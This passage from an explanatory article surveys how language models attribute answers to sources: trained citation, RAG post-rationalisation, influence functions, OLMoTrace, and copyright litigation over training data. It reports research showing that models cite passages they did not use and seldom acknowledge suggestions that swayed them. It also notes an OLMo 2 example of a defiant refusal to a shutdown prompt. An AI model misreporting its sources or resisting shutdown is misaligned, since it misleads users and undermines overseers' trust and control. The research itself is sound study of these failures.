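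Like source-aware training, the method must be applied during training, and developers can't add it to a finished model if they no longer have its training data. Mo and colleagues also leave open whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources. They think tags might interfere with one another or exceed what the model can hold.

### What nobody has shown at frontier scale

The largest model in the document-level experiments has 14 billion weights, and Huang and colleagues say they do not know whether the gains would continue, level off or reverse at around 100 billion. Their training collection is also small, at 390 million tokens, or about one ten-thousandth of the 4 trillion on which the small OLMo 2 model trained. For a corpus that size, adding synthetic text at the same rate would mean generating some 28 trillion more tokens and paying to train on them. Khalifa and colleagues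 suggest labelling only selected sources, such as Wikipedia. That would cost less, but it would leave out the sources that copyright claimants and auditors are most likely to ask about, which developers would have the least reason to select.

The order of training may matter as much as the amount. In both studies, the models trained on the labelled documents after pretraining, just before the practice questions. The invented facts that researchers inserted into OLMo models faded as the models trained on other text, and links between facts and titles might fade in the same way if the documents were spread through months of pretraining. Neither study tested this, or whether the links survive the long reinforcement learning that commercial models now receive.

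This training also weakens the model's other abilities, though the small experiments give only a rough idea of how much. After further pretraining with active indexing on the RepliQA documents alone, a model's *perplexity* on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 6.7 to 26.5. Training on the same documents without any titles raised it to 32.2, so most of the harm came from the narrow range of the documents. The damage would presumably be smaller with a broader collection. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56.0 to 50.5 percent, a drop large enough to matter to a commercial developer.

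Researchers working on larger models have started to prepare for citation training. *Internalizer* (2026), a method for very large language models, converts a document into an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights from which the model can reproduce the text. Each passage keeps a tag for its document and position, because the designers expect later citation training to require this information.

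## Does a correct citation show that the document produced the answer?

A correct citation does not by itself show that the document produced the answer. The scores for trained citation measure only whether a document supports the answer, and a document can do that even if the model learned nothing from it. This difference hardly mattered for Khalifa and colleagues because each of their made-up facts occurred in only one document. They left facts that occur in several documents to future work.

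With real data, a model can learn a fact from one page and the identifier from another. Suppose a model learns the opening year of the Velmouth lighthouse from a travel forum during pretraining, when documents carry no identifiers. The developer then continues training on a labelled collection that includes *Harbour Notes*, a pamphlet that gives the same year, and the model learns to follow "1874" with the pamphlet's title. When someone asks when the lighthouse opened, the model answers "1874" and cites *Harbour Notes*. The citation is scored as correct because the pamphlet was in the collection and states the fact. But a model trained without the pamphlet would also have answered "1874", so the pamphlet affected only the citation.

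This probably happens often in the experiments on real documents. Huang and colleagues attached titles to Wikipedia articles, and the models they used had almost certainly been trained on Wikipedia already.

### Three documents that state one fact

Suppose that exactly three documents in a training collection (the pamphlet, a shipping almanac and a town history) give the year the lighthouse opened, and that the model can learn the year from any one of them. A researcher with unlimited computing power trains a new model on every possible subset of the three, keeps the rest of the data the same, and asks each model when the lighthouse opened.

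| Documents left out | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 1874 |
| Any one | 1874 |
| Any two | 1874 |
| All three | 1851 (a guess) |

A removal test on the pamphlet compares the first two rows and shows no influence. The same test shows none for the almanac or the history, although the three documents together fully account for the answer. A model that accurately reported influence by this test would cite nothing. If it cited any one of the three, the citation would correctly identify a document that supports the answer, but not the only source.

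The *Shapley value*, from game theory, is one way to divide the credit. It considers every order in which the documents could be added and credits each document with the share of orders in which adding it changes the answer. Here only the first document added changes the answer, so each gets one third. The calculation needs a model for every possible subset of the documents, or eight models for three documents and over a million for twenty.

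The result also depends on how many times the model must encounter a fact to learn it. If it needed all three documents to learn the year, removing any one would change the answer, so each would count as fully influential. Models build up facts over repeated encounters, so real cases probably fall between these two.

Experiments on real training data also show that a model can still learn a fact after documents supporting it are removed. *Rewriting History* (2025) added and removed pretraining documents relevant to particular facts, and found that removal made the model less likely to learn a fact but did not always prevent it. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued training a model on Persian text to see which facts it carried over from English. The model scored 39.9 on the harder questions with every Persian sentence that mentioned both halves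 of a fact, such as a person and a birthplace, deleted from the training text. It scored 25.8 with every mention of the person deleted. The researchers suspect that the model learned the connection from documents that mention the two in separate sentences. A developer who removes only the passages that state a fact may therefore leave much of the evidence for it in place.

### When the model may already know the answer

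External citations, which come from systems that use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), are easier to study because an experimenter can edit the retrieved text and ask again. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call an external citation *faithful* only if the passage supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany and given a passage that names Berlin would write the same sentence with the same citation whether it read the answer in the passage or remembered it. If it remembered the answer, the citation is correct but *post-rationalised*, meaning that the model reached the answer in another way and then attached a passage that fits.

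Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They gave it questions that people had typed into a search engine, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked again. The added phrase alone doesn't support the answer, so it shouldn't lead the model to cite that passage. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time if the passage was random, 57 percent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent if the original answer had cited it for something else.

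These figures come from one model, and the test had no control. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added control runs without the pasted words. The control matters most for passages that the original answer had already cited. The model cited all of them again somewhere in its answer even without the pasted words, so a high rate for these passages is uninformative unless the test checks which sentence the citation belongs to. For relevant but uncited passages, the pasted words drew the citation in 9 to 15 percent of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets and in 3 percent on a set built from web pages. Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers, including those in which the phrase did not reappear, which partly explains why these rates are lower than the 57 percent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers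 did not reduce the rate.

In one of their examples, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

The example shows that the model chooses citations partly by matching words. It doesn't show that the model answered from memory, since it could have read the Ledger article, answered from it and then cited the wrong passage. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models answer from memory by changing a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asking the question again. They could tell that a model had used the passages if it gave the changed fact, and its memory if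 it gave the original.

Between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 1.2 percent for the smallest model to 13.3 percent for one about thirty times larger. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so a reader can't tell the two apart by whether a citation is present.

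Abbas and colleagues also ran a standard automatic check of whether the passages support each claim, and it separated the two kinds of claim no better than chance. This result is partly due to a weakness in the checker, which failed to detect that the edited passages no longer contained the date the model gave from memory.

I would treat the percentages as rough, because they vary with how far the researchers moved the date. Qwen2.5-7B kept to its memory in 4.6 percent of cases when they moved it by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3 percent when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model that keeps to its memory may still have used the passage, by reading the date and rejecting it as absurd. The test also shows only which source the model follows when memory and passage disagree, while most users see answers where the two agree.

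### Looking inside a model as it cites

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that decide whether to add a citation. They asked the model each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with a similar sentence about something else. Then they used *activation patching*, which copies some of the model's internal values from one run into the other and measures how the output shifts. Their measure was how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop. They scored each patch as

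score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant),

where each term is the strength of that preference in one run. A score of 1 means that the copied values fully restored the citation, and a score of 0 means that they had no effect.

No single component controlled citing. The model's early layers appeared to detect that a name in the question also occurred in the document. Given the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and a question about Uganda's capital, the values at "Uganda" in the question were enough to restore or remove the citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a shortcut running alongside the process that produces the answer may determine whether the model cites.

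The researchers could also change how the model cited sources with little effect on its answers. When they made the components they had found 20 percent stronger, the model supplied more than 90 percent of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers stayed almost as accurate.

The evidence that citing and answering are separate processes is suggestive but incomplete. The researchers did not map how the model produces its answers, so they could not check how far the two processes overlap. Their irrelevant documents were also about other subjects, so the model could always cite correctly by matching names. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. The study covers one model with 8 billion weights and mostly uses single documents.

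### Training a model to report influence

Even if models cite by shortcuts, they might learn to report influence when training rewards them for it. Zhou and colleagues tried this with a method called CREDIT. They gave models a question along with information that points to a particular answer, such as a user's guess, then applied their removal test, which reruns the question four times without that information. The information is influential if the model first gave the suggested answer and then repeated it in at most one rerun. It is *non-influential* if the model first gave a different answer, or if the suggested answer came back in at least three reruns. If it came back in exactly two, they left the case unscored.

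For example, one user asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas* and wrongly suggested J.R. Ewing. The model answered "J.R. Ewing", but without the suggestion it answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times, so the suggestion was influential. Another user asked how many houses a game of Monopoly has and suggested 32. The model answered 32 with or without the suggestion, so it was non-influential even though it was correct.

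The researchers asked each model to end its answer with a line naming the information it had relied on, or "none". They scored these lines by *balanced accuracy*:

BA = ½ (TPR + TNR).

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of influential pieces of information that the model credits. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of non-influential pieces that it does not credit. A model that credits everything scores ½ (1 + 0) = 0.50, and so does one that credits nothing. GPT-5 mini credited 71 percent of influential suggestions and 65 percent of the others, so it scores ½ (0.71 + 0.35) = 0.53.

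Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. Nine of them, including recent models, rarely credited the suggestions that influenced their answers. Claude Opus 5.5 credited 10 percent of these suggestions, and GPT-6.1-sol credited 17 percent. GPT-5.5 scored highest because it credited 55 percent of influential suggestions and 23 percent of the others. Suggestions rarely changed the models' answers, so each score rests on 126 to 396 influential cases.

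CREDIT fine-tunes a model on the model's own answers, with only the last line of each rewritten to match the influence measured by the four reruns. The training examples covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, results from tools such as web search, and answers from another AI system. The table gives balanced accuracy on 105 trivia questions with user suggestions. The last column counts only cases where the model's answer agreed with the suggestion.

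| Model | Before training | After training | After training, agreeing answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The last column matters most here. A rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores 0.76 to 0.89 over all answers for the first three models, so a large part of the overall gain could come from noticing agreement. Among agreeing answers, that rule scores 0.50, because the suggestion supports every one of them. The trained models still separated the suggestions that had changed their answers from those that had not. This is direct evidence that a model can learn to report whether a suggestion changed its answer, beyond whether the suggestion supports the answer.

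The gain came from the influence labels. When the researchers shuffled the labels, Qwen3-8B scored 0.50. When they instead trained the same model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, it reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part users read. Telling the untrained model to name only information that had changed its answer left it at 0.51.

The trained models still make many mistakes. Qwen3-8B was wrong in 339 of 2,121 responses across several types of information. Its errors include the two trivia questions above, where it reported "none" for the J.R. Ewing answer and reported that it would not have given the Monopoly answer without the user's suggestion. On the larger set of 1,708 questions, all four trained models scored about 0.80. Zhou and colleagues recommend rerunning the model without the information in high-stakes settings. A single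 rerun matched their four-rerun labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97.

### Why this does not yet extend to training documents

CREDIT covers information in the prompt because an experimenter can delete that information and get a new answer within seconds. Its training set for Qwen3-8B had 27,498 labelled examples. To produce the same labels for pretraining documents, a developer would have to retrain the model without each document, or without each group of documents when several state the same fact. Even for prompts, when the information conflicts, the computation grows with the number of pieces. If some pieces matter only together, the experimenter must also rerun the model without combinations of them.

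When a user suggests an answer, the model's weights still contain whatever it would have answered without the suggestion. The model can learn to credit the suggestion when its own knowledge is weak, and some of the results fit this explanation. Asking an untrained model whether it knew the answer predicted influence to some extent, with balanced accuracies of 0.56 to 0.77 among answers that agreed with the suggestion, though CREDIT usually did better. The influence of a training document, however, depends on what the model would have answered if it had been trained without that document. Nobody has produced those weights, and I see no reason to expect a model to know what they would answer.

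Zhou and colleagues' training also transferred unevenly, which is a reason for caution. The trained models got better at crediting some kinds of information absent from their training, such as a user's claim to be a professor. But they barely improved on notes in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on user suggestions got worse at crediting tool results, with its score falling from 0.72 to 0.53. CREDIT also teaches a model to write "none" whenever it would have given the answer from its weights, so it treats all training documents as a single uncredited source.

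The definition of influence and the practice of scoring omissions and false credits together should carry over. The training method might too, on a small scale. A researcher could fine-tune many small models with different documents left out, measure which answers change, and use the results as labels to train a model. Using invented facts would let the researcher control how many documents state each one. It is unknown whether a model trained this way could report the influence of documents outside the experiment.

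### When support is enough

A defender of trained citation can reply that most readers don't care how the model got its answer. Someone who wants to know when the lighthouse opened needs a reliable document that gives the year, and *Harbour Notes* is just as useful if the model learned the year from a forum. I think this is right for checking a fact, and a post-rationalised citation can even be slightly better evidence. If the model copied the year from the pamphlet, its answer adds nothing to what the pamphlet states. If it learned the year elsewhere, a second source supports the pamphlet, provided that source didn't copy it.

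A model that looks for a document to fit its answer may pass over documents that contradict it. If the answer is wrong and the collection is large enough, the model can probably find a page that makes the same mistake. Wallat and colleagues also point out that legal and medical documents can be hard to check, and that readers may trust a citation because they assume the model worked from it. The reader has to open the document and judge whether it is reliable, and for a disputed question should look for others as well.

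Support is also enough for finding further reading and for giving an auditor a shortlist of documents to inspect, but not when someone will act on the claim that the document produced the answer. A scheme that paid authors by citation would pay the pamphlet's author and not the almanac's, although the two contributed equally. Similarly, deleting only the cited document would not remove hazardous knowledge that other documents also contain. Influence and support may align more closely in larger models, as the fact-tracing study found, but that doesn't solve the problem of redundancy.

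## What can outside attribution methods show, and at what cost?

*Outside attribution* methods look for the training documents behind an answer without asking the model, so they require access to the training data. Some search the data for the answer's words. This takes seconds even across trillions of tokens, but it can only show that the words were there. Others estimate how much each document changed the model. These estimates are evidence about causal influence, but they take far more computation, and only retraining the model can check them.

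### Searching trillions of tokens for matching words

The Allen Institute for AI offers a search tool for its OLMo models, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *OLMoTrace*. It covers the whole of a model's training data. For the OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool highlights the parts of a response that occur word for word in the data and lists documents that contain them. It works in five steps:

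1. It finds every stretch of the response that occurs verbatim in the training data, keeping only stretches that are not part of a longer match. A stretch cannot run past a full stop or a line break, or start or end in the middle of a word.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. The software multiplies together how common each token in a stretch is, so long stretches with rare words get the lowest values. It keeps the lowest-scoring stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
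3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch. If more than ten contain it, the software picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and combines repeated extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores how many distinctive words a document shares with the question and the response.

Reading through the corpus each time would make the first step too slow, so the software uses a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. All the places where the text continues "the lighthouse opened in" are therefore next to each other in the list. The software looks up a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, and about 40 halvings are enough for trillions of positions. If the corpus doesn't contain the whole phrase, the search ends where the phrase would have been.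 One of the two entries next to that spot shares the longest possible opening with the phrase, so the software needs only one search per starting point in the response to find the longest match.

The search took 4.46 seconds per response in a test on 98 conversations, where responses averaged 458 tokens. It ran on ordinary processors, with the index on 40 terabytes of solid-state disk.

A match is direct evidence that a document was in the training data, because anyone can open the document and see the words. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused or supports the output. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about Hobbits. The model could have learned the phrase there or from any other text that contains it. Matching can also miss a real source, because when a model learned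 a fact from a paraphrase, its output may share no long phrase with that source.

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) separate a text's presence in the training data from its effect on the model. They fine-tuned a model with half a billion weights on web text mixed with copies of maths test problems, then used a text-similarity tool to look for the leaked copy of each problem. The tool found the copy for 89.8 percent of the problems the model had memorised and 94.2 percent of those it had not, so its results did not show which copies the model had learned from.

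### When the model changes the names

Exact matching is also easy to disrupt. A model that writes code often reuses a program from its training data but renames the variables to suit the user. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, imitated this by replacing some of the recurring names in fragments of known programs with random strings. They then searched 100,000 programs for the original and scored the results by *mean reciprocal rank*, which is the average of one divided by the position of the right program. The score is 100 percent if the right program always comes first and 50 percent if it always comes second.

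With fragments of 60 tokens, about six lines of code, OLMoTrace scored 44.3 percent and the researchers' own tool 89.6 percent. Every changed name breaks a long match into short pieces, and many unrelated programs contain the same short pieces. The researchers' tool picks 100 candidates by comparing numerical summaries of whole programs, then counts how many tiny snippets each candidate shares with the query, so a changed name affects only a few snippets. OLMoTrace did better with longer fragments, reaching 67.3 percent at 480 tokens. With fragments of 7 tokens, which are unlikely to contain a renamed variable, OLMoTrace scored 26.1 percent and the other tool 10.5 percent.

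The comparison was probably uneven, because the OLMoTrace scores are for altered code, while the scores for the researchers' tool appear to come from a set in which only about half of the fragments went through the renaming procedure. That is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points, since the researchers' tool lost only four points on average when the chance of renaming each name rose from 10 to 60 percent. A more important limit is that the fragments were taken straight from the corpus, not generated by a model. Gurioli and colleagues also left out heavily rewritten code, since it may draw on many programs and have no single right source. Paraphrased prose would raise the same problem.

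### Estimating influence from gradients

An *influence function* estimates the result of a removal test on a training document from the finished model, without retraining. For a training document x_train and an answer x_test, it is

I(x_train, x_test) = g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train.

The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts a text, and is high when the model gives the actual words a low probability. g_train is the *gradient* of the loss on the training document, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. g_test is the same list for the answer. The raised T means that the formula multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The total is large when the weight changes that would help the model predict the document would also help it predict the answer.

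H is the *Hessian*, a table that describes how the loss over the whole training set curves as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Thousands of documents together determine some combinations of weights, so removing one document would barely change them. The inverse reduces the contribution of these combinations to the score and increases the contribution of combinations that few documents determine. A positive score predicts that the model would do worse on the answer if it had trained without the document.

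The formula takes a lot of computation because it uses the inverse of the Hessian, H, which has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 49 billion billion entries. Researchers therefore replace H with GᵀG + λI, where G is a table whose rows are the training examples' gradients, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and λ is a small number that ensures the sum has an inverse. This avoids calculating the curvature directly, but the new table is just as large.

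### Making the calculation smaller

The usual remedy is *random projection*. A layer of the model turns a list of I numbers into a list of O numbers, so its gradient is a table with O rows and I columns. Multiplying this table on both sides by fixed random tables shrinks it to d₂ rows and d₁ columns and roughly preserves comparisons between gradients. LoGRA (2024) and TrackStar (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues) both compress gradients this way. They calculate each training document's compressed gradient once, store it, and reuse it for every question.

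Heavy compression makes the estimates worse, and light compression still requires a lot of storage. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million weights. Shrinking a layer's gradient sixteenfold still leaves a curvature table of more than 80 gigabytes for the largest layers. Reading the stored gradients from disk is also slow, taking up 96 percent of LoGRA's time in one test.

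Li and colleagues found that the rows of a compressed gradient are often close to multiples of one another, so they can store it as one column and one row whose product approximates the full table. For the largest layers of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, this replaces 176,128 numbers with 944 in their most detailed setting. They similarly shrink the curvature table by keeping only the few hundred directions in which the gradients vary most.

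One test compared LoGRA with a new attribution method on the 2.2 million examples used to fine-tune OLMo-3-7B. LoGRA stored 1,639 gigabytes of gradients and took 13 minutes to score a batch of 1,000 questions. A smaller version of the new method needed 81 gigabytes and 36 seconds, and a larger version needed 647 gigabytes and 8 minutes. Quality was measured by the *tail-patch score*, which is how much more probable the model's answer becomes after one extra training step on the top-ranked examples. The smaller version scored slightly worse than LoGRA (0.50 percent against 0.55 percent), and the larger version scored better (0.99 percent).

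Building the store took about 70 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip. For Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, building it with 3.8 million examples took 180 to 200 hours on two chips. Both tests covered only fine-tuning data, and Li and colleagues leave a test at pretraining scale to future work.

### How closely the estimates match retraining

The tail-patch score measures the effect of extra training on a document. Measuring the effect of removing the document requires retraining the model without it, which researchers rarely do because it takes so much effort.

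Li and colleagues ran such a check on GPT-2 small with just 1,024 training passages. They trained one model on all the passages and 50 more, each leaving out a different randomly chosen passage. Because random variation between training runs can hide the effect of a single passage, they repeated all 51 runs with 50 different random seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. For each of 487 test passages, they compared the measured effects of the 50 removals with the estimated effects. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for their method and 0.36 for LoGRA, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

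The estimates are more reliable for groups of passages ranked highest or lowest. In a larger test with 232,585 passages but only ten queries, removing the 128 passages ranked highest for a query raised the model's perplexity on that query by 0.87 on average, while removing the 128 ranked lowest reduced it by 0.07.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report much closer agreement in *dattri-LLM*, a software library for this kind of calculation. Their best method, which follows each step of a training run, reached a correlation of 0.845 on GPT-2. They trained the model further for a short time on 512 passages, then replayed exactly the same run with one passage missing. A developer who kept enough records of a training run could in principle do the same, but someone with only the finished weights could not. They also ran the test on OLMo-3-7B, with equally short training. The library handled 3.2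 times as many passages per second on average as the fastest rival, and it worked on models with up to 110 billion weights. Those speed tests scored only 512 training passages per run, so they show that the calculation fits on the hardware but give little evidence about searching a whole corpus.

Dagli and colleagues tested attribution on pretraining data directly, using models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights. Their method, STRIDE, divides the training data into many overlapping subsets. For each subset, it learns a small adjustment to the model's internal values that imitates the effect of training on that subset, which avoids computing gradients over the weights. It then applies all the adjustments to a question. If the subsets that help with the answer tend to include a particular document, STRIDE credits that document.

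One way to score an attribution method is to test how well the sum of the documents' credits predicts the results of training on different subsets of the data, with 0 meaning no relation. STRIDE scored between 0.158 and 0.179, depending on the size of the model. On the largest model, it scored 0.167 and took 9.9 hours on one chip, while LoGRA scored 0.114 and would have taken an estimated 52.3 hours. A simple comparison of texts by meaning, which uses no information about the model, scored 0.128 in about 3 hours. All these scores are too low to justify naming one document as the cause of one answer.

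In one published example, OLMo 2 7B received a prompt about humans trying to shut it down and responded with a defiant refusal. The document that STRIDE ranked as most influential was guidance for federal contractors on what to do in a US government shutdown. The researchers did not retrain the model without that document, and the shared word "shutdown" seems to explain the ranking as well as influence does.

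Gradient-based and similarity-based methods also assume, as Dagli and colleagues point out, that the effect of removing a group of documents is the sum of the effects of removing each one. This assumption fails for well-known facts. For the three documents about the Velmouth lighthouse, that sum is zero, even though removing all three changes the answer. A measure based on probabilities may pick up a small effect from each document, but the sum can still be far smaller than the effect of removing all three.

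### Documents that state a fact and documents that move the model

The two families of method search for different things, so they often return different documents. In tests by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, the passages that TrackStar picked changed the model's predictions more than sentences stating the fact did. A plausible reason is that another page repeating a fact changes little in a model that has already learned it, while a passage on a related name or subject may still shift its predictions.

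Tests of fact tracing tend to favour word search, because the documents that count as correct usually share words with the question. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, by altering names in the supporting documents, for example replacing Microsoft with Google. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the word search method BM25 then found 31 percent of the supporting documents among its top 50 results. A method that compares gradients found 63 percent, as did one that compares only the model's internal representations of the texts and needs much less computation.

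Jiao and colleagues also retrained models without the documents that the attribution methods had picked, which changed the models' factual predictions the most. The methods did less well on harmful text. When the training data included safe refusals styled like the toxic examples, the methods often flagged the refusals, while software built to detect toxic text was hardly affected. Anyone using these methods to trace hazardous knowledge could likewise flag and remove the wrong documents.

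### Who pays, and when

The computation needed to estimate influence depends partly on the method. When Jiao and colleagues selected pretraining data for a model with 1 billion weights, comparing gradients took 11 times as much computation as choosing data at random. Comparing representations took 4.3 times as much, and BM25 took barely more than random selection. The resulting models performed about equally well. Two of the more elaborate influence methods would not run on an 8-billion-weight model.

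Trained citation seems to add little computation when the model answers a question, since the model names its source in a few extra tokens. But the developer has to do the training beforehand. Nobody has tried active indexing on a corpus of 4 trillion tokens. Extrapolating from Huang and colleagues' longest training run, it would take about 3.3 million hours on H200 chips, not counting the time needed to generate the 28 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

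Li and colleagues cut their OLMo examples to at most 1,024 tokens, so 70 hours of building the influence index covered at most 2.3 billion tokens. By the same rough arithmetic, indexing 4 trillion tokens for a model of that size would take at least 125,000 hours, or about one twenty-sixth of the time for active indexing. The ratio is only a guide, because the models and training settings differed.

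Whether the influence index or trained citation is cheaper depends on how many questions are asked. Over 4 trillion tokens, the index would take up between 150 terabytes and 1.2 petabytes, depending on the setting, and one machine would need between 18 hours and ten days to search it. A single question would take almost as long as a batch of 1,000, because the software has to read the whole index either way. With the faster setting, a developer would need to run about 180,000 batches before trained citation became cheaper. A popular chat service that showed a source with every answer might reach that number, but an auditor with a few hundred questions would not.

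| Method | Who pays, and when | Cost of more questions | Access needed | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (OLMoTrace) | Whoever holds the corpus, once per corpus | Seconds on ordinary processors | Training data | Membership of the matching words |
| Influence estimates (LoRIF) | Whoever holds the model and corpus, once per model | Under 10 minutes per batch for 2.2 million examples; 18 hours or more for 4 trillion tokens (extrapolated) | Weights and training data | An uncertain estimate of causal influence |
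| Retraining without a document | Whoever runs the test, for each document or group | At least one new training run, and many to average out chance | Training data, training code and hardware | Causal influence |
| Trained citation | The developer, before release | A few tokens | The model; also the training data, to check the citation | Support, in about one citation in three |

Users can get source reports from a model with little effort once a developer has trained it to give them. Ordinary prompted references need no such training, but many of them are invented. Readers also have to check trained citations, and because about two in three are wrong, checking can take longer than asking. If the developer has the training corpus and the question is only whether certain words were in it, OLMoTrace takes fewer resources than trained citation and is more reliable.

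For most people with a stake in the answer, access is a bigger obstacle than money. An author or regulator without the training data can't run any of the outside methods in the table, whatever their budget. A developer could run a word search for them without publishing the corpus, since OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider holds the training data. But Liu, Blanton and colleagues note that such a tool makes copyrighted and personal material in the data easier to find, which gives a commercial developer a reason to refuse. If it refuses, outsiders have only the model's own reports and membership inference, which looks for traces of a text in the model's predictions and has trouble detecting a single document.

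## Could a model's citations count as evidence in a copyright dispute?

In a United States copyright case, a source report could help the claimant prove only that the defendant actually copied from her work, mainly by suggesting that the work was in the training data. She also has to prove that she owns a valid copyright and that the copy is substantially similar to the parts of her work that copyright protects. A registration usually settles ownership, and a judge or jury decides similarity by comparing the two texts.

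How much a citation of *Harbour Notes* helps its author depends on which copy she objects to. If she objects to the copy the developer made for training, she mostly has to prove that her pamphlet was in the training data, since developers copy whole documents and similarity is rarely in doubt. If she objects to an answer, its wording has to match hers. Copyright protects wording, not facts, so an answer that gives the Velmouth lighthouse's opening date of 1874 in different words doesn't infringe her copyright, even if it cites her pamphlet. A citation is more useful when the words do match and the developer argues that the model produced them without copying. That defence is plausible for short passages, since a model can sometimes complete text it never trained on.

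A developer can also argue that its copying was *fair use*, a US defence in which courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market. A model's list of its sources has little bearing on any of these factors. Fair use is OpenAI's main defence against The New York Times, and Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* reports that the Justice Department supported it in a filing.

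### What claimants have used as proof

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Mishcon de Reya's *Generative AI*, a law firm's tracker of such cases, describes an exhibit with 100 outputs from GPT-4. The newspaper gave the model a short snippet from the start of an article, and the model continued with text that copied or closely followed the original. OpenAI accused the Times of hacking, saying it had made tens of thousands of attempts and exploited a bug. The Times called the accusation irrelevant and false. The number of attempts affects whether ordinary users would ever see such text, but it matters less for whether OpenAI copied the articles, because a long passage is very unlikely to match by luck even in tens of thousands of tries.

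The Times also used evidence from outside the model. It said in its complaint that its website is the largest proprietary source in Common Crawl, the web archive weighted most heavily in GPT-3's training. According to OpenAI's own account, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the company gave the Times machines for reviewing data, and it fought but then obeyed a court order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed.

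Internal messages provide evidence that no model could report. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling the company's models "particularly good at predicting text of news articles". According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping 'the largest theft of labor'*, a researcher told Brockman about a "hack to get around nytimes paywall".

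GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, needed much less in its Munich case against OpenAI. It asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of particular songs and compared the answers with the originals. Intellepedia's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* explains that the court accepted this comparison as a way to show whether a model has memorised a work. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports that the judges treated the memorised lyrics inside GPT-4 and GPT-4o as copies, even though the models store them only as probabilities, and that they held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs.

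GEMA's prompts are more convincing than the Times's in one respect, because a request that names a song contains none of its lyrics, so every matching line came from the model. But lyrics appear on many websites, so a match shows only that the model learned the words, not which page supplied them. That was enough for GEMA, whose members own the words wherever they appear. OpenAI has appealed, and Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten von Reinhard Mey* (2026) reports the company's argument that models learn statistical patterns and store no copies that anyone could simply retrieve.

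GEMA has since won against Suno, whose models generate music. In Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*, GEMA says Suno had admitted training on the songs before the lawsuit and disputed only that it had to pay. The judges also heard research on extracting training data from models, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

In two American cases about books, the courts focused on how the companies had obtained their copies and what harm had followed. *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (Dunning and Bepko, 2026) describes *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which the judge found that training the Claude models on books was fair use. He refused to excuse copies from pirate websites, which Anthropic had allegedly kept in a permanent library even after deciding not to train on some of them. He then defined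 the group of authors who could claim as those whose books were in the pirate datasets. A model's report of its sources could not have established who belonged to this group, because a model retains nothing of a book that its developer downloaded but never used for training.

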